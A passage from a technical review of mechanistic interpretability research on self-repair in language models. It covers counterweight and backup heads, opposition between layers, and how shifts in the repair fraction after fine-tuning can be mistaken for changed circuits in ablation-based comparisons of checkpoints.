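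The primary component could affect 81 of the units that Ahmad and colleagues selected. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed significance.

They fitted each line to three doses (+1, 0 and −1) and then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new measurements with an R² ranging from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. This is good evidence that the average response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The new doses lie between the old ones, and both a curve through the same three points and straight segments joining neighbouring points predicted the new measurements better. Each measurement is an average over several hundred pairs of prompts, so if a unit switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each prompt, its average could still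 rise smoothly.

For most units, the response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1. Some of the zero and mean ablations they examined fall outside this range.

### Predicting the slope from the weights

If the opposition is already present in the trained model, its strength should be visible in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the primary component's write direction matches each later unit's read direction, and compared the result with that for random units in the same layer. In all four models, units with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

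The match predicts which units respond most strongly, but not the value or sign of the slope. Determining whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay still requires an intervention. The match also correlates about equally well with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model, and the two relationships can't be separated with these data.

### Back to the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the units in these experiments themselves, so they repeated the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where the important heads were already known. They used name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the primary component and paired each prompt with a version with the two names swapped. They measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, where the intervention can have an effect.

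Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next steepest. The other six were name-mover 10.0, four of the backups from Wang and colleagues' list (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9), and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues also class as a backup.

This is the best evidence so far that some backup heads respond gradually, contributing more as the name-movers' signal weakens, well before it is gone. Two other backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded at all, so the experiment does not explain what makes them active in other ablation studies.

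The remaining head, negative name-mover 11.10, had a curved response to the dose. It received much of the name-movers' signal through head 10.7, which was also responding to the dose. When Ahmad and colleagues set the dose of head 10.7 together with that of the name-movers, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. The apparent strength of one counterweight can therefore depend on whether others are allowed to respond. McDougall and colleagues had found a related interaction between the same two heads. Head 11.10 suppresses a token less when head 10.7 has already suppressed it, so ablating head 10.7 often leads head 11.10 to suppress the token instead.

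### Two figures for normalisation

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect by rescaling everything left in the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues measured something different, the share of the total change in a later neuron's contribution that comes from rescaling that contribution. This share was at most 4.5% in the three neurons for which they calculated it, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

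In the Gemma results, moving the primary neurons to a dose of −1 on false statements made the final normalisation amplify the surviving terms by about 8%. The later neuron contributed −0.72 in the intact model, so this amplification would change its contribution by only −0.06. Its contribution actually rose by 1.33, which normalisation cannot explain. However, the same 8% accounts for about 0.2 of the 2.8-logit margin after the intervention.

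Ahmad and colleagues also intervened differently, replacing a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, and at large doses the residual stream often grew. Their 4.5% is therefore not an upper bound on how much normalisation restores after a deletion.

### How far the law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that all self-repair comes from the release of opposition that was present before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. The new results strongly support released opposition as the explanation in particular components, but they come from a narrow set of experiments.

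Apart from the IOI test, all the evidence comes from one true/false task, with the answer read at one token position. The units were also selected because their effect on the vocabulary was easy to interpret, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the whole model. Compensation by units with less interpretable effects would not appear in the results.

Another limit is that the dose changes only what differs between the two prompts in a pair. Suppose the name-movers also write a general signal that some name has been copied, and a backup stays inactive as long as it receives that signal. Exchanging the names would leave the signal in place, so the backup would stay inactive, but deleting the name-movers' output might activate it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that barely responds in the intact model and becomes active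 only under ablation.

### Layers that oppose the layer before them

Opposition between components extends beyond a few heads and neurons to whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) took the outputs that layers add to the residual stream and computed the cosine similarity for each pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. A negative similarity means the two layers write in opposing directions.

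In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other. Their average similarity was about −0.2 and in some cases as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern.

Two neighbouring layers could also write opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier. To test whether the later layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the scaling. When they removed the contribution, the similarity between the two layers' outputs often became positive, most strongly in early layers, which means the later layer was writing some of what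 the missing layer would have written. If the later layer were only erasing the earlier layer's output, the similarity would have risen only to zero. The relationship between similarity and scale therefore looks more like a line with a negative slope and a positive intercept, as in a gradual backup.

Using a linear approximation of the later layer's response, Patrawala and colleagues found that this layer almost completely cancels some of the directions the earlier layer wrote and strengthens others. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several possible features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. At the last part of the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

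The opposition between layers develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger and spread to more layers after that. Two OLMo 2 models showed the same progression. So the architecture alone does not produce the opposition, and further training can change its strength.

These results concern vectors in the residual stream, not answer logits, so they do not give a repair fraction for any task. Correction between neighbouring layers also cannot account for all self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks this correction but has copy suppression and backup heads.

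### Why models compensate at all

Nobody ablates a model's components in normal use, so protection against ablation looks like a waste of parameters, as McGrath and colleagues noted. Training with dropout would favor backups, but their Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout. They conjectured that training might have a similar effect by itself if weight updates occasionally broke a component.

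Dropout could still affect how much a model compensates, though the evidence is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2 small, but Pythia also uses separate embedding and unembedding matrices, which might matter just as much. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that dropout is associated with less correction between layers, because GPT-2 and Phi-3 lack this correction and both use dropout after their attention and MLP layers. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of dropout because the model families differ in many other ways.

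Released opposition needs no such explanation, because the opposing component can be useful in the intact model. Copy suppression improves predictions when earlier components copy a token too readily. It also appears to limit overconfidence. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They caution that limiting overconfidence may be a side effect and not the reason the head formed. Either way, the compensation after an ablation would be a by-product of what the head always does.

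Rushing and Nanda favour iterative inference as an explanation for backups. On this hypothesis, each layer improves a rough prediction already in the residual stream, and several heads in different layers can do the same job. The first head to detect that the job needs doing does it and writes a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the job remains undone, so a later head does it instead. This later head is an ordinary part of the model that was not needed while the first head was intact.

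There is some evidence from the IOI circuit that the ability to compensate is already present before ablation. The backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, even when nothing has been ablated. They also began copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name-mover heads normally read, from before any name had been copied. In GPT-2 medium, some heads contributed less when Rushing and Nanda fed the heads' own output back into their input, as if that output were a sign that the task was complete.

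Iterative inference cannot apply to every head, though. Self-repair appears to be absent for induction and previous-token heads, and in circuits like IOI, heads with different jobs depend on one another in sequence. Rushing and Nanda themselves describe the hypothesis as speculative.

### What the intact checkpoints can reveal

A researcher comparing two checkpoints can measure standing opposition before running the main ablation. If a later component lowers the margin by 0.2 in the base model and by 0.6 in the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model may have more opposition that the ablation could remove. A negative contribution alone doesn't establish this, because the later component might be responding to something other than the primary component. Reducing the primary signal slightly, say to a dose of +½, shows whether the later component responds to it and gives an estimate of the slope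 in each checkpoint.

This procedure works for head 10.7 or an erasing neuron, but a backup can contribute nothing in either intact checkpoint and still restore very different amounts in the two after an ablation. The small dose will reveal a backup that responds gradually, but it may have no effect on one that switches on abruptly, which the researcher will find only by removing the primary component's signal.

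## How a change in compensation can pass for a changed circuit

Ablating a head yields one number per checkpoint, the drop in the margin. This drop depends on the head's direct effect and the share of that effect that the rest of the model restores, and fine-tuning can change either or both.

### One drop, two unknowns

Let p be the head's direct effect on the margin and ρ the repair fraction. An ablation that brings the direct effect to zero removes p, and later components and the final normalisation give back ρp. The measured drop L is therefore:

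L = (1 − ρ)p

Over a set of prompts, p and L are averages, and ρ is the average compensation divided by the average direct effect. The formula does not generally hold if ρ is instead the average of the per-prompt fractions.

Between two checkpoints, the drop changes by:

ΔL = (1 − mean ρ) · Δp − (mean p) · Δρ

Here Δ is the fine-tuned value minus the base value, and each mean is taken over the two checkpoints. The equation is exact for changes of any size. Its first term is the part of the change due to the head and its second is the part due to compensation, but the ablation experiment measures only their sum.

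The drop in each checkpoint is not enough to separate the direct effect from the repair, because many combinations of the two produce the same drop. A drop of 2.5 could come from a direct effect of 2.5 with no repair, 5 with half of it restored, or 25 with 90% restored.

The drop is most sensitive to compensation when compensation is strong. McGrath and colleagues found a ρ of about 0.7 in Chinchilla's middle layers. If fine-tuning lowered ρ to 0.6, the drop would grow by a third even if the ablated layer had not changed. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would double the drop.

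### Four checkpoints

The example below uses invented numbers for one head, h, in a base model and three fine-tuned versions of that model. All effects are in logits.

| Checkpoint | Direct effect p | Repair fraction ρ | Restored (ρp) | Drop L | What fine-tuning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | 2/3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | – |
| A | 3.0 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Only the compensation |
| B | 7.5 | 2/3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Only the head |
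| C | 6.0 | 5/6 | 5.0 | 1.0 | Both |

The drops follow from the first formula:

- Base: (1 − 2/3) × 3.0 = 1.0
- A: (1 − 1/6) × 3.0 = 2.5
- B: (1 − 2/3) × 7.5 = 2.5
- C: (1 − 5/6) × 6.0 = 1.0

The second formula gives the changes from the base model:

- A: (1 − 5/12) × 0 − 3.0 × (−1/2) = 1.5
- B: (1 − 2/3) × 4.5 − 5.25 × 0 = 1.5
- C: (1 − 3/4) × 3.0 − 4.5 × 1/6 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

The head contributes exactly as much in checkpoint A as in the base model, but the drop from ablating it is two and a half times as large. A researcher who compares the two drops may therefore conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the head. That conclusion would be correct for B, but A and B have equal drops, so more prompts would not help to tell them apart. In C the head's direct effect has doubled, but the drop is the same as in the base model.

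The drop can even move in the opposite direction to the head's contribution. If fine-tuning reduced that contribution from 3.0 to 2.5 and eliminated all compensation, the drop would grow from 1.0 to 2.5.

Calling B a case where "only the head changed" assumes that later components respond in proportion to the head's signal, so they restore 5.0 logits instead of 2.0 without any change in their own weights. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured behave roughly like this within the normal range of the signal. But if the later components could never restore more than 2.0 logits, ρ would fall to 0.27 and the drop would be 5.5. Normalisation can also change ρ, because the amount it restores depends on the whole surviving margin, which fine-tuning can raise through unrelated components. A different ρ therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning altered the components that compensate.

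### Rankings and "emergent" heads

Suppose the model has a second head, k, with a direct effect of 2.0 and no repair in any checkpoint. Ablating k always lowers the margin by 2.0. In the base model, ablating h lowers it by only 1.0, so k ranks above h even though h contributes more. In checkpoint A the order reverses, although neither head's contribution has changed.

Circuit discovery usually turns such scores into a list of members. As Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, researchers measure continuous effects and then apply a somewhat arbitrary threshold to decide which components are in the circuit. With a threshold of 1.5 logits, h is outside the base circuit but inside the circuits of A and B, so someone comparing the circuits would conclude that h had emerged in both. That is false for A. In B, h's contribution did grow, but h already contributed more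 than k in the base model. If fine-tuning instead started from A and restored the base model's compensation, h would seem to disappear.

Published comparisons use both membership and magnitude. Park and colleagues score the connections between components, keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and repeat this every 100 training steps to see which heads enter or leave. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) counts the components and connections that change between checkpoints. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) instead estimates how much the loss would change if each connection were set to zero. When a comparison keeps a fixed number of connections, a head can also drop out merely because others now score higher.

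Many of these scores are estimated from gradients, which takes much less compute than running separate ablations but does not avoid the confound. The gradient passes through the later components, so it includes the response of any counterweight. It can also miss backups altogether.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why a circuit search can miss backup paths. They describe an OR gate, a component that stays active as long as at least one of its inputs is active. A circuit needs only one of those inputs to reproduce the model's output, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit discards the others. By their analysis, simple gradient estimates of the effect of corrupting an input detect none of the inputs, while methods that remove connections one at a time detect some of them. In the language models they examined, OR gates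 typically joined backup paths for the same function.

Chen and colleagues note that incomplete searches can return different circuits on different runs. A search might therefore find one head that feeds an OR gate in the base model and a different one in the fine-tuned model, even though both models contain the same gate and inputs. It would then look as if fine-tuning had removed the first head from the circuit and added the second.

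Even for a single checkpoint, the circuit found depends heavily on the method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits from a gradient-based method with those from ACDC, which tests connections one by one, in five models. The overlap, meaning shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit, fell from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.28 in the largest. Some of this disagreement arose because the gradient-based circuits performed poorly. At the size of the ACDC circuits, they kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, against 79–99% for ACDC. Still, the results show that the same model can yield different lists of connections. They don't give an error rate for a careful comparison of two checkpoints, which would use one method for both.

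Rankings also depend on the state of the other components. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) scored every head in two ways. First, they ran the model on a normal prompt but gave the head its output from an altered prompt. Then they ran the model on the altered prompt but restored the head's normal output. Both methods swap the same two outputs, so they would give the same score if the head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model.

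When the altered IOI prompts used three unrelated names, the rank correlation between the heads' scores in the normal and altered runs was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the alteration only swapped the two names, a much smaller change, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. The difference between a head's two scores is an interaction term. This term is negative for the backup name-movers, which keeps their scores low in the normal run. Since the ranking can change this much when only the surrounding activations differ, a different ranking after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the heads themselves have changed.

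### Why the membership defence weakens

The defence of circuit discovery from Rushing and Nanda, that it only needs to identify which components matter, amounts to an inequality. If t is the threshold for membership, a component stays in the circuit as long as (1 − ρ)p is greater than t, or equivalently:

ρ < 1 − t/p

With a threshold of 0.1 logits, a head with a direct effect of 3.0 stays in the circuit unless compensation restores more than about 97% of that effect, whereas a head with a direct effect of 0.2 drops out once half is restored. The defence therefore holds as long as few components have effects close to the threshold. McGrath and colleagues likewise expect automated ablation to remain informative, because compensation is typically below 100%.

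This is a good defence for finding the main components of one model if repair is partial, but it fails when repair is complete. In the three smallest Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, ablating the retrieval heads raised the margin slightly, so no threshold on the size of the drop would have included those heads as a group. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts, the kind most circuit studies use.

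Components that can substitute for one another cause a related failure. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort numbers, using the same recipe but different random seeds. Ablating certain components with large gradients one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. The gap varied widely between seeds. In one model, the losses were 9 points individually and 14 together. In another, single ablations slightly improved accuracy, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye counted a sequence as correct only if every number was right, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the models clearly differ in how well they tolerate the loss of a single component.

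When checkpoints are compared, the defence does not cover claims about magnitude. With a threshold of 0.1, head h is correctly included in the circuits of both the base model and checkpoint A, but the claim that it became two and a half times as important is still false.

Claims about which components belong to the circuit are also less safe in a comparison, because it lists only the components whose status changed. This leaves out components that are far above the threshold in both checkpoints or far below it in both. The list is therefore likely to contain many borderline components, which Rushing and Nanda warn may be wrongly included or excluded when repair differs from one component to another.

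Suppose that thresholding misclassifies three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in the base model and three others in the fine-tuned one, and that fine-tuning really changed whether two more belong to the circuit. Each circuit is about 98% accurate, but comparing them gives eight changes, six of which are false.

A circuit's mechanism can also change while its membership stays the same, as checkpoint C illustrates. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. In the median case, all the connections in the condensed circuit also belonged to the circuit found in the original model, compared with 8% of those in a random set of the same size. But the paper cautions that this overlap cannot show that the computation stayed the same, because training had changed the weights.

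### Whether a changed backup is a changed circuit

Suppose a dormant backup in the base model can compensate for ablating h by restoring 2.0 logits, but the backup in checkpoint A can restore only 0.5. Both models behave identically until someone ablates h. Whether fine-tuning changed the circuit depends on whether the backup counts as part of it.

A circuit can be defined as only the components that carry the behaviour in the intact run. The dormant backup is then excluded, and the base model and A have the same circuit. The IOI results show that such a circuit can account for normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced circuit, without the backups or the negative name-movers, by ablating everything outside it. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46.

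Rushing and Nanda give another reason to leave backups out. An ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and which the model was not trained to handle. Its response may then be a side effect unrelated to how it processes real text. Normalisation is the clearest example. However, the backup name-movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, so a change in a backup could affect the model's behaviour on prompts outside the study.

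This definition gives a different result if the compensation comes from a counterweight. Suppose the counterweight only erases what h writes. It then subtracts 2.0 logits from the intact margin in the base model and 0.5 in A, so fine-tuning has raised the intact margin by 1.5 logits. Because the counterweight is active in normal operation, the circuit has changed even though h is the same. The values of p and ρ are identical in the two cases, so they can't show whether the intact circuit changed. If Ahmad and colleagues are right that most apparent repair is existing opposition being released, this case may be common.

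The completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues implies a broader definition. They imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds only one can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly but has missed half the mechanism.

To detect such omissions, let F be the average margin, M the full model and C the proposed circuit. M∖K and C∖K are the same two with a set of components K also ablated. For every K that is part of C, the following difference should be small:

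|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

In the two-circuit example, if K is the circuit already found, removing it leaves nothing of C, while the full model still works without K. This large difference shows that C is missing something. The reduced IOI circuit fails in the same way because it has no backups to take over when the name-movers are ablated.

By this standard, the backups belong to the circuit, and the base model and checkpoint A have different circuits. Ablating h lowers the margin by 1.0 in one and 2.5 in the other, so no single circuit can reproduce both effects.

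Completeness is hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets K that exposed the largest differences, and found some for which even the 26-head circuit was off by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin. A comparison may therefore involve two incomplete circuits, and some of the differences between them may come from what each search missed.

Gong and colleagues also favour including backups, arguing that an explanation should describe how responsibility shifts when part of a circuit fails. They prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Measuring components one by one in two intact checkpoints therefore cannot establish that the checkpoints have the same complete circuit.

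### Which component is responsible

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the components that would compensate if that layer were ablated. They suggest that the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused an outcome in a particular case, might help answer this.

Mueller compares backup heads to a standard example of what philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. By the simplest test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break. Ablating a head applies the same test, and has the same problem when the head has a backup.

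*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) contrasts this simple test with the theory of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows some facts to be held as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that is kept fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was the cause. The equivalent for a transformer is to ablate the head while holding its backups at their intact outputs. This assigns responsibility to the head that produced the effect in the intact model, and measures it by the direct effect p instead of the drop L.

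The analogy works less well for counterweights. If a counterweight in the base model subtracts 2.0 logits only because h has added 3.0, holding the counterweight fixed gives h a measured effect of 3.0. But h raises the margin by only 1.0, which is what the ordinary ablation measures. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that a layer's direct effect is hard to interpret when a later MLP is bound to erase part of it. Neither p nor L is the head's single true effect. Mueller also notes that causes in neural networks usually add up, each with a measurable share, so responsibility may be a matter of degree.

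### Stating the claim

A base-versus-fine-tuned study therefore has to say which claim it is testing. In the constructed example, three claims that might all pass for "the head became more important" or "the circuit changed" have different answers:

| Claim about the change from the base model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head contributes more directly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model loses more when the head is ablated | Yes | Yes | No |
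| The rest of the model restores a different share | Yes | No | Yes |

A difference in ablation drops shows only how much more or less performance the model loses when a head is ablated after fine-tuning than before. That may be all a researcher needs, for example when deciding which heads to prune. A researcher who claims that fine-tuning strengthened a head also needs evidence about the head's direct contribution, and one who claims that the circuit changed must specify whether backups count as part of the circuit.

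## What fine-tuning has been found to do to compensation

A shift in compensation can look like a changed circuit, but few studies have measured whether fine-tuning causes such a shift. The most direct evidence comes from an appendix in which Ahmad and colleagues repeated their true/false experiment on the base versions of four instruction-tuned models. Chhabra and colleagues tracked the self-repair of one head while they fine-tuned GPT-2 small. There is very little evidence about preference training or reinforcement learning, and the best-known comparisons of circuits before and after fine-tuning did not measure compensation.

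### Counterweights before and after instruction tuning

Ahmad and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used the same prompts, primary neurons and later units for both versions of each model, and kept only statements that both versions judged correctly. They first set the primary neurons to their values from the opposite statement (a dose of −1), and then increased this change up to fourfold (a dose of −7).

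In every model, the same units compensated before and after instruction tuning. The units that the paper calls backups behave as counterweights. In Gemma, 11 units opposed the answer in both intact versions, and all 11 came to support it in both versions at strong enough doses. All six such units in Mistral did the same. In Qwen, the four units the paper features ranked in the same order in both versions. So instruction tuning did not create this compensation. Patrawala and colleagues similarly found that neighbouring layers still correct each other in instruction-tuned models.

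The amount of compensation did change. The table gives the intact margin, summed over the true and false statements, and the share of the erased margin that the counterweights restored. The paper does not report this share for Llama.

| Model | Pairs of statements | Intact margin, base | Intact margin, instruct | Share restored, base | Share restored, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 240 | 2.0 | 8.4 | – | – |
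| Gemma-2-9B | 535 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 470 | 6.2 | 18.9 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 423 | 1.8 | 12.4 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

The base models restored a larger share in all three cases, and in Qwen and Mistral the share was more than twice as large.

Measured in logits, however, individual neurons often respond more strongly after instruction tuning. At the strongest dose, neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral contributed 1.65 logits in the base model and 3.00 in the instruction-tuned one. Between the intact model and the strongest dose, Qwen's most responsive neuron gained 12.1 logits in the base version and 14.5 in the instruction-tuned version. Some neurons responded less after tuning, such as another in Qwen that gained 8.6 logits in the base version and 7.3 in the tuned one. But the intact margin had grown about threefold in Qwen and sevenfold in Mistral, so even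 the larger responses made up for a smaller share of the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning preserved the compensation and, in Qwen and Mistral, increased it in absolute terms. For comparing ablation damage, the share of the direct effect that is repaired matters more, because the drop depends on the fraction left unrepaired. The instruction-tuned models resemble a blend of checkpoints A and B from the constructed example, with stronger signals and proportionally weaker compensation. Both changes make the drop larger. If ρ fell from 0.25 to 0.10, for instance, the drop would grow by a fifth even if the primary component did not change. This distortion is small compared with the three- to sevenfold growth in the margin.

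The published shares differ from ρ, however, because they cover only selected units and are divided by the margin that the intervention erased, which is the loss left after compensation. It is also unclear how the paper combines the units. In a separate check on the instruction-tuned Gemma, a single neuron restored 17% of the erased margin on true statements and 25% on false ones, well above the 6–9% reported for the group. The group figure might be an average over units, or a net total that includes units still opposing the answer. Either way, the shares are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

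The choice of units could also bias the comparison. Ahmad and colleagues found their candidates in the weights of the instruction-tuned models and featured those that responded clearly in those models, so their list would miss a unit that compensates only in the base model. This should make the base models look weaker at compensating, which could explain part of the larger responses in logits after instruction tuning but can't explain why the base models restored a larger share.

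The choice of primary neurons may have the opposite effect. Ahmad and colleagues chose neurons that accounted for much of the margin in the instruction-tuned models. If the same neurons matter less in a base model, the intervention removes less of the margin there, and a given response from the counterweights is a larger share of the loss. Repeating the search from scratch in each base model would show how much either choice matters.

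The individual responses quoted above all come from a dose of −7, far outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues claim their law holds. This matters less for the shares, at least in Mistral, where the base model restored 24–25% at every dose tested. Doses are also relative to each checkpoint's own activations, so if instruction tuning doubled the gap between a neuron's values on true and false statements, the same dose would shift the neuron's value twice as far.

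In Llama, two neurons clearly opposed the correct answer in the intact instruction-tuned model but had only a weak effect in the intact base model. They responded to the intervention in both versions, with the response reaching 0.02 logits in the base model and 0.07 and 0.08 in the tuned one. The response therefore existed before instruction tuning, though it was smaller. Comparing only the intact models might suggest that tuning had created two new opposing neurons.

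These results apply to statements that both versions get right, which in Llama excluded more than half of the statements the instruction-tuned version could judge. Ahmad and colleagues also ran the instruction-tuned models without their usual chat format. This keeps the prompts identical, but compensation might differ in an ordinary conversation.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on a single task

Instruction tuning covers many tasks, but Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on only one, using 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs. They describe the result as amplification, meaning that the existing heads perform the same functions more strongly and additional heads start to perform them too. Their evidence comes from several kinds of measurement, and compensation affects only some of them.

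The claim that individual heads write more strongly rests on direct logit attribution. After three epochs, the attributions of name-mover 9.9, negative name-mover 11.10 and former backup 10.10 had all grown in magnitude. Compensation does not affect these attributions because measuring them involves no ablation, but they are not corrected for the growth of the whole margin. As a share of the margin, head 10.10's contribution increased only from about 11% to 16%.

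Attention patterns also support the claim that head 10.10 changed its role. The head had come to resemble the original name-movers in where it attended and what it wrote. Head 9.9 had also become more selective, attending much less to the repeated name. Compensation cannot account for these changes, because they appear in the intact model. They could still originate earlier in the model, since a head's attention depends on its input as well as its weights.

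The group ablations are weaker evidence. Chhabra and colleagues measured each group's effect within the circuit they had found for each model, which limits compensation from heads outside the circuit. But the backups and negative name-movers belong to the circuits and could still respond, and the fine-tuned circuit also contained new heads that might take over. The paper also reports the absolute change in the logit margin, so a group that accounted for a constant share of the margin would show more than three times the effect after fine-tuning because the margin had grown.

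A similar problem affects the estimate of how much the new heads contribute. Chhabra and colleagues ran the original circuit alone in each fine-tuned model and compared its margin with that of the newly discovered circuit:

| Epochs | Margin of the full model | Margin of the new circuit | Difference from the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
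| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

They take the last column as the total contribution of the new components. On that reading, new components supplied about a fifth of the circuit's margin after three epochs and less than 2% after 100, even though the circuit had kept growing. But running the original circuit alone ablates everything that fine-tuning added. If the original heads respond by contributing more, the difference understates the new heads' contribution. The small values at later epochs could mean that the new heads hardly matter, or that the original heads can replace them almost completely.

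### How these changes should affect self-repair

The attribution results suggest two changes with opposite effects on compensation. Head 10.10 contributes far more in the intact model after fine-tuning, so if its output is limited, it can increase less when another name-mover is ablated, which would lower the repair fraction. The negative name-mover is also stronger and reduces the intact model's margin more, so an ablation can remove more of that opposition and raise the repair fraction. The net effect cannot be predicted from the attributions alone.

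Chhabra and colleagues measured self-repair for one head, 9.9, using Rushing and Nanda's definition. It increased roughly linearly during fine-tuning, until it changed abruptly in what they call a phase shift. They conclude that fine-tuning enhances self-repair and suggest that dropout and the growing number of backups may be responsible, but they tested neither explanation.

This is the only measurement here that tracks self-repair step by step through fine-tuning, but it gives the amount of self-repair, not the fraction of the removed direct effect that was repaired. The direct effect of head 9.9 was growing at the same time, so the curve would have risen even if the rest of the model had kept compensating for the same fraction of it, as in checkpoint B of the constructed example. Showing that compensation itself had changed would require dividing each point by the direct effect removed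 at the same checkpoint.

The result for GPT-2 small therefore doesn't contradict the lower shares in instruction-tuned models. The amount restored can rise while the share stays the same or falls, as happened for several of the counterweights in Qwen and Mistral. The two studies also used different models, tasks and kinds of fine-tuning, and ablated different types of component.

Another experiment suggests that when one part of a circuit changes, the heads that counteract it can change too. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on altered sentences that end with the repeated name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name-movers now raised the logit of the repeated name, and the negative name-movers had begun to suppress it.

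Chhabra and colleagues found this switch counterintuitive, because the negative name-movers already suppressed the old answer and so favoured the new one. McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression makes it less surprising. A head that suppresses whichever token earlier components predict will change its target when their prediction changes, even if its own weights stay the same. If that is what happened here, fine-tuning reversed the task but left the opposition between the two kinds of head in place. The experiment didn't separate changes in a head's weights from changes in its input, so this remains an inference.

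Fine-tuning on other data had much smaller effects. GPT-2's IOI margin was 5.39 after fine-tuning on the instruction dataset Dolly, 4.50 after mathematical text, and 3.46 after Wikipedia text, which is slightly below the original model's margin. The Wikipedia result is an exception to Chhabra and colleagues' claim that amplification generalises to these cases. They did not report self-repair for any of the three models, so the trend for head 9.9 may be specific to training on the task itself.

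### Heads that exchange roles during pretraining

Other heads besides 10.10 have taken on new roles during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the IOI circuit and three others through the pretraining of Pythia models, using checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens. They did not study fine-tuning, but their results show that continued training can change individual heads while performance stays stable.

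In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that function just as another head became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall when heads changed roles.

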